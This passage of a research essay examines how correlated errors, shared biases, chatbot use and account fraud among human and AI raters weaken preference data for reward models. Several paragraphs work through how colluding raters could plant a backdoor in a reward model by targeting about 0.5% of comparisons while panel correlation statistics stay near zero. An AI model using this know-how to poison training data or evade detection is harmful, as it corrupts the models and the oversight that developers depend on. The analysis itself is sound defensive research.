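The errors of two judges from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than those of two judges from different developers, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between a Claude model and a Gemini model. More elaborate ways of combining the votes also helped little, with the best stable method closing 11% of the gap to independent voting. On a task closer to preference labeling, where the judges picked the better of two responses, ρ was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

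Kohli also made a rough estimate for people. Ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison favors the humans, however, because the correct answer was whatever most of these same people had said, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct. Kohli also drew the ten labels from the overall distribution of answers, as if the annotators were interchangeable, so the method cannot detect particular people who err together.

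*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) reported similar measurements on preference data. Its main panel had ten judges, made by using five small open models with two styles of prompt each. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the judges had a ρ of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation can mislead a developer who uses a panel to compare two systems. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether the panel significantly favored one side. In one category of prompts, 28% of the sets gave a significant result only when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent.

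They also tested a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs. Its ρ was 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Yet their majority was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten small-model judges on the same pairs (with ties counted as wrong). Each frontier judge was right more than 90% of the time, which mattered far more than their lack of independence. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn that the effective number of judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be, and that their estimates may not carry over to very different judges or tasks, which would certainly include human raters.

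### The same correlation can do different damage

Even among equally skilled raters, ρ does not determine how often the majority is right. For example, two panels of nine could both have a ρ of 0.39 and raters who are each right 70% of the time. On the first panel, everyone copies one member's answer on a random 39% of comparisons and works independently on the rest, and the majority is right 82% of the time. The second panel has an opinion leader who doesn't vote but is also right 70% of the time. On each comparison, each rater separately follows the leader with probability 0.62 and otherwise works independently, and the majority is right only 72% of the time.

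Adding raters widens the gap. A very large panel of occasional copiers would be right 88% of the time, compared with 70% for a very large panel with the leader, which is the same as the leader alone. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) credits the general point to the economist Serguei Kaniovski, who showed in 2010 that skill and pairwise correlation together do not determine the majority's accuracy.

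A large enough panel can overrule a mistaken leader if its raters don't follow the leader too often. Suppose each rater follows the leader with probability π and otherwise is right with probability p. When the leader is wrong, a rater is still right with probability p(1 − π), and if this is above ½, the majority of a large enough panel will almost certainly be right. For raters who are right 70% of the time, π has to be below about 0.29. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) proves that when the leader is exactly as skilled as the raters, the error correlation ρ equals π². In that case, ρ has to be below about 0.08. At ρ = 0.05, the effective number of raters can never exceed 20, but the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% as the panel grows.

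If a developer doesn't know how the errors are related, there is still a guarantee that uses only the pairwise correlations. The political scientist Krishna Ladha proved it in 1992, and Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate it. For raters of equal skill, it simplifies to

P(majority right) ≥ (p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/m],

where m is again the effective number of raters. The guarantee is cautious: for nine independent raters who are right 70% of the time, it promises 63%, when the true figure is 90%. For a large panel to be sure of beating a single one of these raters, m must exceed about 12, which again requires a ρ below 0.08. The agreement with the leader's threshold is no accident. An opinion leader is close to the worst way for a given amount of correlation to arise.

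Negative correlation even helps. Arrhenius and Markström give the example of a group in which a bare majority is always right, but its members keep changing. With three raters, exactly one is wrong on each comparison. Each rater is right only two-thirds of the time, yet the majority never errs. The correlation is −0.5, the lowest possible for three raters. Real raters are unlikely to take turns like this, but raters with opposite biases would move a panel's correlation in that direction.

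Positive correlation is also less harmful if it is confined to small groups. Pivato proved that large majorities still converge on the truth if the average covariance between voters' errors shrinks toward zero as the group grows, even if some voters remain highly correlated. For example, suppose 100 raters work in ten teams of ten, with a ρ of 0.39 inside each team and 0 between teams. They are equivalent to 100/(1 + 9 · 0.39), or about 22 independent raters, compared with 2.5 if ρ were 0.39 between all 100. An eleventh team would add another 2.2, while ten more members for an existing team would add almost nothing. This is probably the best statistical argument for recruiting raters from separate groups, provided that the groups make different mistakes.

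Braha and de Aguiar found a similar pattern in simulated networks where people repeatedly imitated or opposed the views of those they met. Networks dominated by a few well-connected people had more correlated votes and less accurate majorities than networks where people mostly influenced their neighbors.

### Raters who never meet can still be wrong together

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks economists whether a recession is coming and stops them from communicating with each other. If the banks' published accounts are misleading, most of the economists will still be wrong. Shared instructions can mislead raters in the same way.

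Dietrich and Spiekermann address this by looking at one problem at a time, with everything that influences several voters held fixed. Errors are then independent, but the voters' skill varies from problem to problem, and on a misleading problem each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, provided that easy problems are more common than equally misleading ones. But as groups grow, their accuracy approaches only the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share on which voters do no better than a coin toss. If 20% of comparisons mislead the typical rater and the rest are easy, even a panel of thousands will be right only 80% of the time.

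If the condition about easy problems fails, a larger panel can be worse than a single rater. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, each voter is right 99% of the time on the half of the problems that are easy and 49% of the time on the other half, which are slightly misleading. One voter alone is right 74% of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only about half the time, because it is almost certain to get each misleading problem wrong. Adding raters can therefore turn a reward model's noisy training labels on misleading problems into consistently false ones.

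### Why ρ says little about colluders

All these results assume that errors happen by accident at a steady rate. Colluders choose where to be wrong, so the two raters paid by the same party in the earlier example had an error correlation of only about 0.06. Collusion can be even harder to detect in a larger panel.

Suppose the same nine raters judge every comparison in a dataset, and each is wrong 30% of the time. Five of them collude to give the false answer on 0.5% of the comparisons, the rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor took hold in the reward model. Over the whole dataset, the error correlation between two colluders is only 0.012. Only 10 of the 36 pairs of raters consist of two colluders, so the panel's average ρ is 0.003. By the formula, the nine raters are worth 8.8 independent ones, so the panel looks almost fully independent even though the colluders decide every comparison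 they target.

More careful measurement helps only a little. With 1,000 gold questions (tasks with known answers), the random error in an estimated correlation is about 0.03, more than twice the correlation of 0.012 between two colluders. Telling that correlation apart from zero would take around 30,000 gold questions, and they would have to include the targeted kind of comparison in its usual proportion. If none of them contains the attacker's trigger, the colluders' answers will be as independent as anyone else's.

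Independence can in principle be tested without known answers. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) showed in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* that for three classifiers (programs that sort items into two classes), the counts of the eight possible voting patterns almost always reveal whether their errors are related. But the researchers expect real samples to contain some correlation, so they consider the test of limited practical use. A project that applied it to human raters would probably find correlation whether or not any of them were colluding.

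A panel can look more independent as its decisions get worse. To simulate a failure, Hossain and colleagues altered the labels in a preference dataset so that the judges most swayed by the order of the two responses supported the wrong one on up to 20% of pairs. Majority decisions became less reliable, but the average correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the implied effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. This can happen when a subgroup votes against everyone else, because negative correlations between the two groups lower the average.

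Collusion is much easier to detect when the developer looks only at the targeted comparisons. Five independent raters with a 30% error rate would all be wrong together on about one comparison in 400, while colluders are all wrong together on every comparison they target. A developer who suspects a particular company or political topic can check those comparisons separately. If the colluders are planting a backdoor, the developer would first have to guess the trigger.

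## Do separate raters make the same mistakes?

Raters agree more often than the 50% expected if they chose between two answers at random, but they still disagree a great deal. InstructGPT's raters chose the same answer 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, and did not use their ratings for training. Raters in that group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. At Anthropic in 2022, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

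It is tempting to take a figure like 63% as a sign that raters at least err independently. But agreement depends on the raters' accuracy as well as on the correlation between their errors. If two raters both have error rate q and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability q² + ρq(1 − q), and it follows that

agreement = 1 − 2q(1 − q)(1 − ρ).

The agreement rate alone can't determine both how accurate raters are and how correlated their errors are (ρ). Independent raters who are each right 76% of the time would agree on 63% of comparisons. Raters who are right 60% of the time and have a ρ of 0.23 would agree just as often, but even an unlimited number of them would be only as informative as about four independent raters of the same accuracy. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate fits a ρ of 0 if its raters were right 84% of the time, and a ρ of 0.43 if they were right 60%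 of the time.

Accuracy is hard to establish because most comparisons have no answer key. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) created one by having a Claude model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality. Practicing attorneys preferred the version intended to be better in 67% of comparisons. If InstructGPT's raters had been equally accurate, their ρ would have been about 0.38. Their tasks were too different from these legal tasks for this to be an estimate, but the published agreement rate clearly allows for a lot of shared error.

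Raters can also agree with each other and still be inaccurate. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalyzed SummEval, a dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers scored the same 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowdworkers worked anonymously, yet one crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The crowd's average correlated with the experts' average at 0.07 at most. The benchmark was meant to compare the 16 programs that wrote the summaries, but the crowdworkers' scores varied with the article and not detectably with the program.

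Nobody knows what the crowdworkers were responding to, though it wasn't the length of the summaries. They were native English speakers who had passed a screening and received the same instructions as the experts. But the experts had a second round in which they saw one another's first scores. Narayanan cautions that the data don't show which panel was right.

### Longer, friendlier and more confident answers

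The best-documented bias that raters share is a preference for longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence of it from several separate data-collection projects. The bias is usually small. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the chosen answers were on average only slightly longer and slightly more positive in tone than the rejected ones. *Cheems* (2025), a project to build Chinese reward models, found that its human annotators also preferred moderately longer answers, but tended to choose the shorter one when the gap was very large. The preference therefore isn't limited to raters who work in English. Some of it may not be an error, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user needs.

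Majority voting amplifies a slight bias that raters share. Suppose two answers are equally good and each rater independently picks the longer one 55% of the time. The majority of nine raters will pick it 62% of the time, and the majority of 101 raters will pick it 84% of the time. If a reward model instead learns from single labels, it will give the longer answer a bonus of log(55/45), or 0.2. This bonus is small, but it favors length on every prompt, so the language model can increase its reward everywhere by writing more. This may partly explain why, as *Reward Bias Substitution* notes, RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight skew toward length.

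Confident wording is more troubling because it can hide factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, recruited native English speakers with perfect approval records from the research platform Prolific. In the first experiment, one group rated the overall quality of 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), and another group marked errors in the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the quality scores most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

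For the second experiment, the team generated 1,500 texts with hidden instructions that told the models to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. Separate groups of raters judged quality, errors and style, and the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. The raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers, and the gap was widest for the assertive texts. The raters reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertive texts seemed better or good texts seemed more assertive.

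Carelessness probably doesn't explain this. In the first experiment, some pairs included an answer to a different prompt as an attention check, and the raters scored that answer lower more than 97% of the time. They also agreed fairly well about factual errors. A project that used attention checks and agreement to measure quality would have approved these raters, even though confident wording influenced their judgments in a predictable direction.

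Raters also reward flattery. One study reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. This bias could be especially hard to find in a project like Anthropic's, where the rater also wrote the prompt. Two raters with opposite politics would reward opposite answers, so their labels would seem to reflect different views even though both would teach the reward model to agree with the user.

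### Raters who disagree with themselves

Raters disagree with each other partly because each of them is inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which the same person scored two nearly identical items. It uses two datasets: PRISM, in which people scored answers from 21 language models, and PluriHarms, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Scores at least 15 points apart counted as inconsistent, which happened in 20% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Another gave the highest possible harm rating to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the lowest to a rewording of it.

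In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored harm 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. A large panel would average out purely random inconsistency, but not a difference in one direction like this. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The raters' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little of their inconsistency, so screening on those characteristics would not have kept the inconsistent raters out.

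Carelessness, rather than a shared permissive outlook, could explain some of the inconsistent raters' difference, because on a scale that ends at 100, random errors about an extremely harmful prompt can only lower its score. Either way, the errors go in the same direction, which makes a majority vote less reliable. It is unknown whether removing such raters produces a better reward model. The result also matters for capture, because whoever sets the cutoff for consistency could change nearly a fifth of the majority labels without altering any ratings.

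### Differences of country, background and values

Other disagreements are not mistakes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, and others prefer a secular one.

To measure how much such preferences vary, the team had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. One was a model's default answer. The other three expressed opposite values or a balance between them, such as traditional against secular values, or economic and physical security against self-expression. In every country, average preferences centered on the balanced answers, but a substantial share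 of people leaned toward each combination of values. Much of a rater's preference therefore can't be predicted from their country.

Zhang and colleagues then built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers. This overlap lets researchers check whether judgments cluster by country or background, which is impossible when only one person judges each comparison.

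Raters can reveal their differences only if the available answers differ too. When 21 leading models answered the survey's prompts in English, their answers matched the values of only 41% of people. When four answers were sampled from the same model in the usual way, an average of only 15% of sets included at least one that expressed traditional values. A pool of raters from five countries choosing among four secular answers will produce much the same labels as a secular pool from one country. PRISM has this problem even though its organizers balanced the raters demographically and used answers from 21 models. Standard training methods struggled to learn either of the survey's two main value dimensions from PRISM. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

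A rater's background may also affect comparisons less than absolute ratings. Narayanan previously analyzed DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which every rater judged every item, and found that demographic groups differed in how strict they were rather than in which items they flagged. A strict rater and a lenient rater can still agree on which of two answers is safer. If this pattern is general, recruiting raters from more groups would change harm ratings more than it would change safety comparisons.

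Ghafouri and colleagues propose separating differences of value from error by testing whether a judgment stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded, or the answers are reordered. They examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had scored identical answers to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. In 25 of them, the content (such as a greeting) gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 14, the answer could reasonably look good by one standard and bad by another. Four cases suggested confusion about the task, and only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled attitude.

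These tests can't detect every misunderstanding. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", when the developer meant "informative", will pass all of them. If most raters in one country read the word that way, the result will look like a cultural difference in values, though clearer instructions could remove it. Developers can check for this by asking raters what they think the criteria mean.

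The distinction also affects the error correlation. If a developer treats the secular reply to the grieving user as correct, raters who prefer the religious one will all be marked wrong on the same comparisons, which raises their ρ even though none of them has made a mistake.

### The missing ρ for human raters

No published study appears to have measured ρ for people who supply preference labels. Measuring it requires several labels and a correct answer for each comparison, and a stable identifier for each rater. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the available datasets don't reliably include rater identifiers. Narayanan audited 13 datasets used for testing AI judges and found that only SummEval allows an item-by-item comparison of two separate panels. Two others, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, include only the three labels that agree most out of up to five, which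 makes the raters look more consistent than they were.

The nearest estimate comes from Kohli's figures for human labels on sentence pairs, which imply a range of 0.08 to 0.16. That range is probably too low because the people who labeled the pairs also defined the correct answers.

SummEval suggests that ρ could be much higher. Any two crowdworkers' scores had a correlation of about 0.49, and the experts' scores explained almost none of it. If the experts were right, nearly everything the crowdworkers had in common was error, so their ρ would be about 0.49 and the five of them would be equivalent to 1.7 independent raters. But the crowdworkers may have been right and the experts may have shared an error, or the two panels may have been measuring different things. A panel of nine is equivalent to 5.0 independent raters if ρ is 0.1, but only 1.8 if ρ is 0.5. A developer could narrow this range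 by having specialists settle the correct answers for a few hundred of Community Alignment's most-judged prompts, leaving out those where the disagreement is about values.

### One chatbot behind many raters

Raters can also make the same mistakes by consulting the same AI tool. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*) paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. A program they trained to recognize ChatGPT's summaries classified 33% to 46% of the workers' summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. There were only 46 summaries, so the plausible range is wider, about 20% to 61%. A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*) repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific and estimated that about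 a third had used AI.

The newer figures vary far more by platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones with about 50 Americans each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They counted participants as AI users if they admitted using AI or pasted text in suspicious ways. This method flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The task and method differed from those of 2023, so the figures don't show how fast AI use grew. No participants on Prolific had closely related internet addresses, but 40.8% on Mechanical Turk did, which may mean that some of them were working together or were the same person.

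Many people who collect such data have noticed the problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed were AI-written, and 14 of the 44 mentioned close similarity between different workers' answers as a sign. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

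The similarity was clear when Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 chose a scientist, and six of those 16 chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants chose a scientist. Many of the 153 named a friend or a dead relative, whom a stranger would have no reason to name.

If raters copy a chatbot's choice between two answers, they copy its mistakes too. The chatbot then corresponds to the opinion leader in Karge's proof, so if it is exactly as accurate as the raters, ρ is the square of the share who copy it. The table applies this to a panel of nine. For the share who copy, it uses the 2025 rates for the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and a middle value of one-third.

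| Share of raters copying one chatbot | Error correlation ρ | Effective number of raters | Panels with a majority of copiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.006 | 8.6 | 0.03% |
| 33% | 0.11 | 4.8 | 14% |
| 84% | 0.70 | 1.4 | 99% |

When 84% of raters use the same chatbot, the panel of nine is little better than a single rater, and the chatbot's output determines nearly every label, regardless of where the raters live or who employs them. Using different chatbots would help only partly. If 84% of raters chose at random among many models whose errors were as strongly correlated as those of Hossain and colleagues' three frontier models, ρ would still be about 0.39, and the panel would be equivalent to 2.2 independent raters.

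The labels might still become more accurate, since those three models were rarely wrong. But the developer would be paying people for judgments that came from whichever company made the chatbot. Anyone who could influence that chatbot's answers about a product or a politician would influence all the raters who consult it, without contacting any of them.

Several countermeasures against AI use have had mixed results in tests. In July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the summary task. With no countermeasure, an estimated 27.6% used AI. A vague request to use their own words had no clear effect. A direct request not to use AI, combined with either showing the text as an image or disabling copy and paste, reduced the estimate to about 16%. However, workers who received the direct request left more of the essential terms out of their summaries.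 Asking workers afterward whether they had used AI was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

In Xu and Malkin's study, none of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use AI seemed to use it, compared with four of the 50 who weren't asked. That difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste reduced suspected AI use, but it was still at least 27.5%. Under that restriction, 29.4% of participants gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 13.7% left no record of their keystrokes, probably because they had tampered with the survey's tracking code.

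All of these studies measured writing, and the results may not carry over to preference labels. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters may be less tempted to use AI, although reading two long technical answers is still work. AI use would also be harder to catch. Xu and Malkin's main warning sign was a participant copying text out of the survey and pasting new text in. A rater who gives both answers to a chatbot and clicks on its choice pastes nothing into the form and leaves no writing style to recognize. Unless the rater admits it, the developer may have to look for labels that match a particular chatbot's choices too closely.

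## Does spreading raters across countries and companies keep them separate?

Recruiting raters in many countries and through many companies is meant to prevent any single employer, government or local network from reaching all of them. An attacker who wins over one vendor, or a ministry that pressures workers in its own territory, would influence only some of the labels.

How much spreading raters out helps depends on how the developer assigns the work. Suppose five vendors each supply a fifth of the data and one rater judges each comparison. Whoever controls one vendor controls 20% of the labels, four times the 5% rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor reached the tuned model. Keeping every vendor below 5% would take more than 20 vendors of equal size. Spreading raters out works better when three raters from three different vendors judge each comparison. A captured vendor then has one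 vote, which matters only where the other two raters disagree. If those two agree as often as InstructGPT's raters did, they will disagree on about 27% of comparisons, presumably the closer calls, which should rarely include clear cases such as requests for help with a murder.

A dispersed pool also lets the developer compare groups. If only one vendor's raters favor a particular company's product, breaking down the labels by vendor will show it.

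Both benefits depend on accurate records of who the raters are, where they live and whom they work for. Journalists investigating the labeling trade give several reasons to doubt those records.

### A market in rater accounts

Scale AI's platform Outlier pays people by the task to write prompts and rank answers. It bases pay on what is customary in each person's country, so the same work earns more on a Canadian account than on a Kenyan one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by the reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, describes the black market that has grown out of this difference.

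People buy, sell and rent accounts in Facebook groups, one of which linked to a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members. Some sellers offer accounts opened with another person's details. In other cases, an owner in a high-wage country keeps the account, lets someone abroad do the work, and splits the pay.

The reporters went undercover on both sides of the trade. They first posed as a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number, who went by Felix, wanted to open an account in the resident's name and said he prepared ten such accounts a day. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked for photo identification. They then tried to buy an account. They paid $70 and then $30, but gave up without receiving the account when the seller demanded another $50. Some sellers evidently cheat their customers too, so the number of advertisements does not reliably indicate the number of working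 accounts.

Finally, they posed as a Romanian account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people answered from Kenya. One showed them a Canadian account from the previous week and said that its owner paid 50%. Another had images from an Italian account, with dates and project names. AlgorithmWatch suggests that Kenyans responded because many of them know the work from Remotasks, another Scale platform, which operated there on a large scale until it left in March 2024.

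Mugo, one of the six, offered a whole team. Mugo said the team had no work because Outlier had blocked all 40 of its accounts. This number is hard to assess because Mugo was looking for business and also claimed to be a project lead at Remotasks, which AlgorithmWatch thinks unlikely. If the number is right, one person controlled 40 accounts at a major vendor, and the vendor's checks eventually caught them.

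AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before working, and that the company monitors behavior for signs of fraud, investigates suspicious accounts, and deactivates them "as necessary". An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters that it had begun to ban significantly more people.

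Business Insider found the same trade on a larger scale. Its reporters counted at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which excerpts the investigation. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. The leading vendors all ban the resale of accounts. Internal documents show that Scale has fought fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years and, to reduce cheating, has barred people in some countries from projects.

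The groups that AlgorithmWatch followed also offered accounts for CrowdGen, Echolabs and the research platform Prolific. An organizer who buys accounts at several of these companies would appear in a developer's records as unconnected raters with different employers.

Location fraud predates chatbots. In the summer of 2018, academics running surveys on Amazon's Mechanical Turk noticed a surge of meaningless answers, many from accounts that shared the same few locations. Ryan Kennedy and other political scientists later reviewed 38 studies and attributed the problem to people who hid their real location to get into the surveys, rather than to bots, as many academics had suspected. They found that the practice was not new but had recently increased. The related internet addresses that Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk in 2025 suggest that the problem may persist.

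### What a false location hides

The simplest damage is to projects that want the views of a particular country. If a developer pays for Italian preferences and someone in Nairobi supplies them, the labels may not show what Italians prefer, even if the rater is careful and honest. The developer may also treat agreement among raters in Canada, Italy and the Philippines as independent confirmation from three continents, when all the labels could come from one team in one room.

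The effective number of raters gives an idea of the cost. Take the earlier example of 100 raters in ten teams of ten, with an error correlation of 0.39 inside each team and none between teams, and suppose that each team is in a different country. On paper they are equivalent to 22 independent raters. Now suppose that one organizer in a single city runs all the accounts in four of those countries, so that four teams of ten are really one team of 40. The effective number drops to

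100² / [100 + 0.39 · (6 · 10 · 9 + 40 · 39)] ≈ 11.

Half the benefit of dispersal disappears without any change in the records, assuming the 40 raters judge honestly. If the organizer tells them what to answer, the organizer will control 40% of the votes on any subject the organizer cares about.

Quality checks do little to uncover such an arrangement, because an impostor who does good work would pass them. The Kenyan with the Canadian account told AlgorithmWatch that platforms suspend accounts because "many people are submitting poor quality work". That is one person's opinion, but it fits the vendors' incentives. A vendor loses money when a client rejects bad labels, and has much less reason to worry about good labels from the wrong person.

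Banning whole countries could make records of where raters are less accurate. A ban raises the value of an account registered elsewhere, and people who have lost their income have a strong reason to look for one. The Kenyans who answered AlgorithmWatch's advertisement kept training AI models after Remotasks left, and at least two of them had moved to accounts registered in another country.

Account sharing can also be innocent. AlgorithmWatch mentions families who take turns on one account and delivery riders who lend theirs for free to friends without work permits. So a vendor that finds two people behind one account knows its records are wrong, but it hasn't necessarily found an attacker.

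### Many brands, fewer companies

Developers spread their work among vendors, and the news agency AFP reported that technology giants contract it out to "a plethora of different companies". But some vendors share an owner. Outlier and Remotasks both belong to Scale. The Pulitzer Center reports that Mindrift, which advertises for skilled AI tutors, is a subsidiary of Toloka, and that Toloka belongs to the Dutch group Nebius, which split off from the Russian technology company Yandex. Raters who sign up with Mindrift may not know this, and a developer that hired Mindrift and Toloka to get two independent opinions would get both from the same corporate group.

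The companies that employ raters are also less dispersed than the raters. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ, places a disproportionate share of the workforce in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where youth unemployment is high and regulation weak. Scale and Mercor have their headquarters in San Francisco, as does Sama, an outsourcing company whose Kenyan employees labeled violent and abusive text for OpenAI. The courts and agencies of one country can therefore reach raters on three continents through their employers. Scale also sells to the US government. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Department of War's AI office raised the ceiling of its agreement with the company from $100 million to $500 million in May 2026. There is no sign that the department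 has tried to influence anyone's ratings, but a developer that wants protection from government pressure would have to consider where its vendors are based as well as where its raters are.

A vendor's size also doesn't show how many people actually rate. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, by the Vienna privacy group noyb (2026), reports that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers. According to an article that beSpacific excerpts, Scale advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees, while Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work for it each week. The first two figures appear to include everyone who has signed up, while the third includes only people who worked.

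A company can recruit far more raters than it gives work to. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli cites a year-long investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly educated recruits had sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. The Pulitzer Center collected thousands of Mindrift's job postings and concluded that they promised no work and served to win contracts from large technology companies. A pool that looks vast in a sales presentation could therefore be a small group of regulars in practice, as Anthropic's was in 2022.

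Subcontracting lengthens the chain further. A developer hires a vendor, the vendor hires a freelancer, and the freelancer may hire someone else. AlgorithmWatch calls the last, unauthorized step "chain lengthening". Confidentiality makes this subcontracting hard to see from outside. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes how a journalist in Brazil asked Meta and the vendor Appen how they trained and paid their outsourced moderators, and neither would answer. The journalist then contacted workers directly and joined their online groups. Workers under pressure and without adequate guidelines had often used ChatGPT to classify the material, so some of the judgments Meta outsourced came from a chatbot.

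A person can also work for two vendors quite openly, since most of this work is freelance. How many do is unclear, and the developer can't tell unless the vendors compare lists. The overlap matters most for panels. Suppose a developer sends each comparison to one rater at each of three vendors. An organizer who controls 10% of the work at only one of the vendors never has a majority. With 10% at all three, the organizer holds at least two of the three votes on

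3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of the comparisons, if chance alone decides who gets which one. Rates of that order have been enough to plant backdoors. If the developer instead sends the same comparison to three vendors that share one owner, the owner can decide all of them.

### Scale AI, Google and Meta

The most detailed account of fraud inside a vendor concerns Scale's work for Google. The business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a program in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's summary in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the program with what the documents call spam: gibberish, false information, and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

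Former contractors told Inc. that many of the spammers were paid anyway. Projects often called for advanced degrees, but a former manager who reviewed contributors' work said that nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled that the department that assigned people once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team. In response to the spam, Scale sent memos telling staff to refuse or remove people from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through a purported detector of ChatGPT's writing.

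Scale's spokesperson Joe Osborne said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents show safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers", according to a statement in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). The two accounts are partly compatible, since Inc.'s documents show spam coming in and Scale says it was removed before delivery. No outsider has established how much spam reached Google, or whether any affected a model. Even a filter that catches gibberish can let through competent work by someone who isn't the expert the client paid for.

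In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale, a vendor that both it and competing developers had used, in a deal that Rijo puts at $14.8 billion. Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer. Reuters reported at the time that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, attributes the decision to rival laboratories' worries that their strategy and technical methods would leak, and concludes that neutrality has become part of what a data vendor sells. Google and Scale had parted by the time Landymore wrote about Inc.'s story. It is unclear how many other customers left. noyb's statement of October 2026 still lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among Scale's customers, but it relies partly on older reports.

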